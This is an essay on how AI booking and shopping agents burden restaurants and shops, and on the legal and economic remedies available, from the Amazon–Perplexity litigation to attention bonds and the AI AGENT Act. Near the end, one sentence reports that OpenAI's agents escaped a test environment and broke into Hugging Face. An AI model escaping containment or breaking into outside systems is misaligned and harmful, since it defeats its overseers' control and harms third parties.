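Companies that place no calls themselves also sell restaurants systems for answering them. HeyGuest's system answers phone calls, web chats, emails and social media messages, and can book, change or cancel a table. Since September 2026 it has been able to read live availability from OpenTable, and all of OpenTable's 70,000 or more restaurants, bars and other venues can use it. iovox, which developed HeyGuest, claims to have supported more than £1 billion of dining revenue in Britain over more than a decade of automating bookings.

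A receptionist of this kind handles every call, whichever company's agent is calling. In the illustration, a restaurant would pay a single deployer at most $180 a month for relief, but would pay up to $600 for a receptionist that handled all 20 calls and did nothing else of value. A receptionist seller that played no part in the nuisance can therefore charge more for ending it than a deployer that helped cause it. Restaurant Online's report on the OpenTable link gives no price for HeyGuest, so we can't say how much of the $600 a restaurant would keep.

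The growth of these services is poor evidence that agents are driving restaurants to buy protection. Futurism's *M(AÎ)TRE D'* describes several that served restaurants before Muse existed, including Maitre-D AI, which started in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2024, and RestoHost, which took calls for more than 150 restaurants in Atlanta. Their developers marketed them to overworked staff as relief from human callers. Phone answering is still not the main use of AI in restaurants. Barmann cites a trade survey in which about 40% of operators were adopting AI cautiously, most of them for jobs like marketing, sorting customer feedback and reading job applications.

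Human callers may also dislike the bot a restaurant buys to deal with other people's bots. *An AI-Powered Ninja Turtle Call Bot Leaves a Pizzeria Shell Shocked* (Selvam, 2026) reports that Cowabunga! Pizza Pies, a pizzeria in Chicago, got many bad reviews after customers complained about its AI call bot, which had a Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles theme. A plainer voice might have annoyed fewer people than a cartoon turtle. But even a plainer bot would separate the restaurant from regulars who used to phone for a chat and a table, and the $600 doesn't include that loss.

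Meta has had a product for small businesses since September. *Meta now has a version of Muse just for small businesses* (Bell, 2026) describes it as an agent that connects to a firm's advertising accounts and analytics on Instagram and Facebook. As described, it is a marketing assistant and would not help a restaurant handle its calls. But Meta now has products for both the people whose agents call and the businesses that answer. If it added an AI receptionist to the business product, it could, unlike HeyGuest, influence how many calls the receptionist had to answer.

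Meta could profit from that position without making any extra calls. If the two versions of Muse could complete a booking together in a second, while a restaurant without the business version still got a three-minute call, restaurants would have a reason to sign up. Meta could widen the gap by improving the service only for members. An outsider would find this very hard to tell from ordinary product development. Meta's handling of requests to stop the calls would be better evidence, as Grubhub's handling of removal requests was.

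### Whether anyone is using calls to win sign-ups

There is no evidence so far that a deployer is offering businesses relief from calls in return for a signature. Keverenge, Faisal, Barmann and Business Quarter describe what agents do when they contact businesses, but none reports such an offer or a business that signed to make the calls stop.

This absence of reports is weak evidence, because by early December 2026 Muse's calls had been available to all its paying American users for only about three weeks. Grubhub's sales methods came to light years after it adopted them, and only because two agencies investigated. Reporters have also spoken mainly to restaurateurs who object to agents. An owner who accepted a connector to stop the calls would have had no reason to contact a reporter.

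Official monitoring is unlikely to fill the gap. Four British regulators are coordinating their assessment of personal agents, but the public invitation to report problems is for consumers and covers consumer rights, privacy and financial services. The Information Commissioner's Office, which is concerned with personal data, says Meta has agreed to voluntary monitoring and reporting on Muse. A restaurant owner who receives too many calls from agents fits none of these categories.

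Comparing Resy, which bans bots, with OpenTable, which has made Muse a partner, could provide more evidence. If agents phone restaurants when they cannot book online, restaurants on Resy should start to get more calls than similar ones on OpenTable. If some of them then move to OpenTable and give the calls as their reason, the extra calls will have brought OpenTable sign-ups, whether or not anyone at Meta or OpenTable planned it.

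## Ways to make the deployer carry the cost

A law can make a deployer pay for the trouble its agents cause without requiring proof of the deployer's intent. Some remedies charge the deployer directly, while others only let businesses refuse the agents at their own expense.

### Asking first or waiting for an objection

Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that in disputes like these, protecting one side harms the other. Blocking an agent's call spares the restaurant but may deprive the diner of a table. If bargaining were free, Coase argued, the legal rule would determine only who pays whom. Suppose a call is worth $3 to a diner and costs the restaurant $1. If the restaurant may refuse the call, the deployer can offer $2 and both sides gain. If the deployer may call regardless, the call still goes ahead, because the restaurant won't pay the $3 needed to stop it. A call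 worth only 30 cents would not happen under either rule, because the restaurant would refuse it if it could and otherwise pay up to $1 to prevent it.

Nobody negotiates over a $1 phone call, since the negotiation would cost more than the call. The initial rule about who bears the cost therefore tends to decide who ends up bearing it, so it matters who can avoid the cost most cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi later made this question explicit. A restaurant knows whether it wants calls from agents, but only the deployer knows that a call is coming, and the deployer can build one system that checks thousands of preferences before dialling. The cheapest arrangement is for each business to state its preference once, in a place where every deployer has to look.

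Google's and Amazon's opt-outs fall short of that because a business has to object to each company separately. If an objection takes 15 minutes of a $20-an-hour employee's time, objecting to one deployer costs $5 and objecting to ten costs $50. A restaurant that loses $2 a month to agents' calls wouldn't bother. If a single register covered every deployer, the restaurant could object once and recover the $5 in under three months. The United States already has a Do Not Call Registry, which telemarketers pay to consult, but it protects personal numbers, not business ones.

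Under opt-in, the burden of staying out, *b*, is zero, and the deployer pays for asking businesses to join. This completely removes the pressure to join, but the deployer loses the wider selection it gets by including businesses that never agreed. Some businesses also lose sales they would have liked, as Grubhub's delisting in California suggests. Requests for consent are a new nuisance for a café that gets one from every new deployer. Consent may also come from a platform instead of the business, as when Google enrolled Shopify's merchants automatically.

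A compromise would allow each deployer one contact with a business, during which the agent must identify the deployer and accept any refusal as permanent. This would limit the cost to about $1 per deployer for a business that objects, and a business that likes the calls would not have to do anything.

### Amazon against Perplexity

A right to refuse lets a business shut out an agent only if the business can detect it. Amazon, which can afford to go to court, has tested how far American law supports this right. Before the AI company Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products could not use Amazon's store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string, a line of text that identifies a program to a website, that would have let Amazon recognise and block Comet's assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025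 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and its Californian counterpart.

On March 9, 2026, the trial court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court reasoned that Amazon had not authorised the access, and that permission from Amazon's customers to enter their accounts did not change this.

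The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the injunction on August 4, mainly because of how the assistant works. It sends screenshots of the customer's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Only the customer's browser, not Perplexity's servers, communicates with Amazon. The act punishes "whoever" gains access without authorisation. The judges held that "whoever" means a person, and that the customer gained access using the assistant as a tool. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the act could expose ordinary people to criminal liability for using an AI browser.

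That reasoning may not help other deployers. According to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Muse runs in Meta's own cloud, so Meta's computers may be the ones that contact the shop. The same is probably true of Amazon's Buy for Me. But a small shop would still struggle to sue Amazon for hacking, because the shop's pages are open to anybody, and the Ninth Circuit has held that copying public data is not unauthorised access.

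On September 10 the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to restore the ban. In its August opinion, the court had said that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21. In it, Amazon relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

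LinkedIn used contract law against hiQ, a company that copied its public profiles, after failing to stop it with the anti-hacking act. A court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and LinkedIn won $500,000 and a permanent injunction.

With a shopping agent, though, the customer has usually accepted the terms. The message that Amazon began showing Muse users in September mentions conditions "to which our customers have agreed". A remedy aimed at the deployer could therefore fall on its customers. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, Eric Goldman comments on McCarthy (2026) and warns that more barriers of this kind would create legal risks for people who don't check whether they may visit each site. Goldman also asks why the law should not back up a preference that Amazon had stated so clearly.

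Contract terms help small businesses less. A restaurant with only a phone number has no terms for a caller to accept. National Law Review's *Agentic AI Commerce* (2026) lists as an open question whether a website's terms bind a customer who never saw them because an agent made the purchase.

### eBay's ban and Amazon's own listings

eBay's user agreement already prohibited robots and scrapers that lacked its permission. Early in 2026 it added "buy-for-me agents", bots driven by language models and "any end-to-end flow that attempts to place orders without human review", according to Value Added Resource's *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents*. The ban covers Amazon's tool of that name. It allows agents that eBay approves, such as OpenAI's Operator, as MediaPost's *eBay Blocks Third-Party Agentic Agents, Looks For New Attribution Models* notes.

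Muse could still browse eBay until November, when eBay began blocking that too. *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta's Muse* (Apetrei, 2026) describes a user who had relied on Muse for a daily digest of watches for sale. When reporters searched with Muse, it sometimes sent them to outside sites that mirrored eBay's listings. A block can therefore push shoppers towards copies that eBay does not control. It also applies to eBay's sellers, some of whom would presumably have been glad to sell to an agent.

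Amazon defends its refusal on the general principle that apps should let other businesses decide whether to take part. In its November 2025 statement about Perplexity, Amazon said food-delivery apps already treat restaurants this way. Eleven months earlier, the FTC had sued Grubhub for listing restaurants without their permission. Amazon itself had been placing orders since April 2025 with shops that had not chosen to take part.

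Amazon's two positions are compatible if the principle only requires a company to leave once someone objects. Amazon removes shops that email it, and it had repeatedly asked Perplexity to leave. But this opt-out rule works much better for Amazon than for a stationery shop. Amazon knew about Comet in time to object before its release, while Mochi Kids found out only after its products were on Amazon.

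### American law on automated calls

Blocking software doesn't help a restaurant that keeps getting automated calls. The main American law on such calls, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, forbids calling a mobile phone with an artificial or prerecorded voice without the recipient's consent, except in emergencies. A similar rule applies to home lines. Recipients can sue for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the caller knowingly broke the law. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial, weeks after New Hampshire voters received calls that imitated President Biden's voice.

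The rule applies even to a single call that asks one question for one customer, whether or not the company is selling anything, if the voice is artificial and the act protects the line. The act's separate limits on automatic diallers matter less here. The Supreme Court confined them in 2021 to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator, and an agent calls a particular restaurant that somebody wants to reach.

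Ordinary business landlines are not among the protected lines, so a plumber who takes bookings on a mobile phone may have a claim that a restaurant with a landline does not. Even the plumber's claim is uncertain, because a deployer could argue that advertising a number invites customers to call it in any voice. The FCC also requires artificial-voice messages to identify at the start who is responsible for them, on business lines as well as others. But the right to sue comes from the consent rules, so it is mostly up to regulators to enforce this requirement. British consent rules for automated calls apply to marketing, so they don't cover a call to book a table.

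Courts would also have to decide who counts as the caller. In 2015 the FCC found that an app was not the sender of a text message when its user chose whether, when and to whom to send it. By that reasoning, a diner who tells Muse to ring a particular restaurant at noon may be the caller, and could in theory owe the $500. If the diner asks for a table somewhere nice on Friday, the agent chooses whether, when and whom to call, and the deployer looks more like the caller. The Ninth Circuit faced much the same problem when it had to decide who had accessed Amazon.

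The FCC proposed in August 2024 to define AI-generated calls and to make callers disclose them. But in June 2025 the Supreme Court held, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson*, that trial judges do not have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. A judge could now decide that an AI agent holding a conversation is not an "artificial voice" under the act.

Congress could extend the consent rule to business lines. Damages of $500 a call would cancel the $18 a month that a deployer gains from burdening each outside restaurant if one in 28 of those restaurants won a claim for a single call each month. The extension would also stop calls that restaurants like, because an owner with empty tables would have to know about the agents and agree to their calls before receiving any.

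### Making the sender post a bond

A price on calls can let through those that are worth more than they cost. Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash proposed such a price for email, called an attention bond, in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (2006). The recipient names a sum, and a stranger must deposit it before the message is delivered. After reading the message, the recipient returns or keeps the deposit. People the recipient already knows can write without a deposit.

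Suppose a sender pays *c* to make contact, values the contact at *s*, and posts a bond of *B*, which the recipient keeps with probability *p*. The sender expects to pay *c* + *pB*, so they make contact only if *s* is at least that much. The table applies this to calls that cost ten cents to place, with a $2 bond. The other figures are illustrative.

| Call | Worth to the sender (*s*) | Chance of losing the bond (*p*) | Expected cost (*c* + *pB*) | Made? |
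|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking a table, Tuesday at 4pm | $1.50 | 5% | $0.20 | Yes |
| Price comparison, one of ten calls | $0.30 | 50% | $1.10 | No |
| Question about the menu, Saturday at 8pm | $1.00 | 90% | $1.90 | No |
| The same question, Tuesday at 4pm | $1.00 | 20% | $0.50 | Yes |

Without a bond, the agent would make all four calls, because each is worth more than the ten cents it costs. With the bond, the agent skips the comparison call and waits until a quiet afternoon to ask about the menu. A flat charge of $1 a call would also stop the comparison call, but the agent would then never ask about the menu, even on a quiet afternoon, because that call is worth $1 and would cost $1.10.

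Loder and colleagues also compared the bond with a filter that perfectly blocks every message the recipient would rather not get. The filter blocks too much, because some unwelcome messages are worth more to the sender than they cost the recipient. If a diner with an allergy would pay $5 for an answer that takes $1 of a waiter's time, the filter blocks the call. With the bond, the waiter answers, the restaurant keeps $2, and both the diner and the restaurant are better off.

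Bonds would also make it expensive to burden restaurants on purpose. The platform in the worked example imposed a $40 burden on each outside restaurant with ten calls that each cost the restaurant $4. Suppose each call required a $4 bond and restaurants kept half of the bonds. The burden on each restaurant would fall to $20, and imposing it would bring the platform an extra $5,500 a month. But the platform would lose $14,000 in bonds to the 700 restaurants still outside and spend another $700 on the calls.

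The scheme depends on recipients returning bonds when they welcome a message. If a restaurant keeps every bond, *p* rises to 1 and only calls worth at least $2.10 get through. That might suit a full restaurant, but a half-empty one would lose the Friday booking. Some businesses might try to attract agents to collect the bonds, though deployers could learn which ones do this and stop calling them.

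Somebody also has to hold the bond money, and phone networks have no system for doing so. If restaurants had to pay a company to collect their bonds, they would again be buying relief from the calls. If a deployer ran the system, businesses would have to sign up with that deployer to be compensated for the calls it made to them.

AI may make bonds more practical than they were in 2006, when few people would have deposited money to send an email. An agent could post a bond, and a restaurant's software could claim it, in a fraction of a second. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect agents to lower the cost of searching, communicating and making contracts, but also to cause congestion. They argue that cheaper identity checks and contract enforcement will allow market designs that used to be unworkable.

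Bonds reduce the number of contacts, but they don't remove the pressure to join that businesses face because of how agents choose. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues simulated a market of AI agents buying and selling. The buying agents tended to accept the first offer they received, which gave fast replies a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better quality. If booking agents do the same, a restaurant whose staff answer the phone between tables will lose diners to one with a connector, even if it gets very few calls.

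### Identifying agents and paying for their mistakes

A business needs to know whose agent it is dealing with before it can claim a bond, demand removal or sue. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose extending the standards for logging in to one website through another. A customer would give the agent a credential showing whom it acts for and what it may do, which websites could check. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue for shared systems outside the agents that would tie an agent's actions to a responsible party and help detect and remedy harm. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has since started an initiative on standards for agents.

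Building such credentials would cost the deployer little and would not, on its own, reduce its gain from burdening outsiders. Deployers have reason to resist them anyway, because Amazon can turn away an agent that identifies itself. Amazon complains that Muse, like Perplexity's assistant, does not identify itself while browsing. Restaurants might also answer agents that identify themselves last, or offer them the worst tables. A rule requiring identification therefore also strengthens the right to refuse agents, and deployers will probably fight over both at once.

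Liability makes a deployer pay for its agent's mistakes. By the earlier figures, a restaurant loses $24 when a table is cancelled too late to refill. If one in ten agent bookings ended that way and the deployer were liable, it would owe an average of $2.40 per booking. It could avoid much of this by asking each diner to confirm in the morning, which would cost almost nothing. The deployer can prevent the loss more cheaply than the restaurant, which may not have the diner's number.

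The deployer should be liable for the agent's own errors, such as double bookings, wrong party sizes and cancellation terms that the diner never saw. Charging it for every cancellation would go too far, because diners who change their minds would have no reason to be considerate. Few restaurants would sue over $24, so the rule would need a fixed minimum award like the one in Illinois's restaurant law. Liability for errors also wouldn't compensate restaurants for the staff time spent on calls that go perfectly.

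### The AI AGENT Act

The strongest objection to a right to refuse agents is that Amazon has one too and may use it to protect its own business. Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising last year, roughly a tenth of its revenue according to TechSpot, and a shopper who sends an agent never sees the sponsored products. Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that Amazon wanted to stifle competition and promote its own AI tools (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon says Muse appears to capture customers' credentials, while Meta says Muse cannot see passwords. Amazon could be trying to protect both its business and its customers' security, and a court would have trouble separating the two motives.

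Approved lists can also entrench large deployers. Meta can negotiate with Walmart and OpenAI with eBay, but a startup with a better agent may not get a reply.

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia released a draft of the AI AGENT Act on June 29, 2026, and introduced it as S. 5051 on July 21. The draft applied to platforms with at least 50 million American customers or subscribers, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents*. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, these platforms would have to let customers appoint outside agents and give those agents the same access the customers have, on fair and nondiscriminatory terms. Platforms could still set security conditions and cut off malicious agents, but would have to report refusals to the FTC. Agent providers would register with the FTC, keep auditable records, and owe their users duties of loyalty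 and care. NIST would identify or develop standards for verifying an agent's identity.

The size threshold eases the conflict between protecting small businesses and restraining large ones. A stationery shop could keep refusing agents, and since shoppers have plenty of other shops, its refusal would not determine which agents survive. Small sellers on large platforms are less clearly protected. If eBay had to admit agents, its sellers might be unable to refuse them.

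Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, raised other difficulties in an analysis that PYMNTS summarises. Nobody yet knows how to prove that an agent stayed faithful to its user. The bill also seems to rely on the FTC being more independent than it is, now that the Supreme Court has upheld the president's power to fire commissioners of independent agencies. Goodman traced the idea to the 1968 Carterfone ruling, which required telephone monopolies to let customers connect their own devices. The European Union's Digital Markets Act now imposes comparable duties on large platforms, but enforcement has been slow.

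Compulsory access also raises security concerns. On the day Warner introduced the bill, OpenAI reported that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Davis Wright Tremaine asks how much compulsory access would increase opportunities for attack. It also notes that the bill does not say whether the consumer, seller, platform or provider bears the loss when an agent exceeds its instructions.

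The bill, which is before the Senate Commerce Committee, would do little for non-customers. Its duties of loyalty and care protect the agent's user, so a restaurant could not rely on them to stop calls that the user had asked for. Registration would make some agents easier to trace, but a provider would have to register only before its agent uses a covered platform's interface, so the provider of an agent that only phones restaurants would not have to register.
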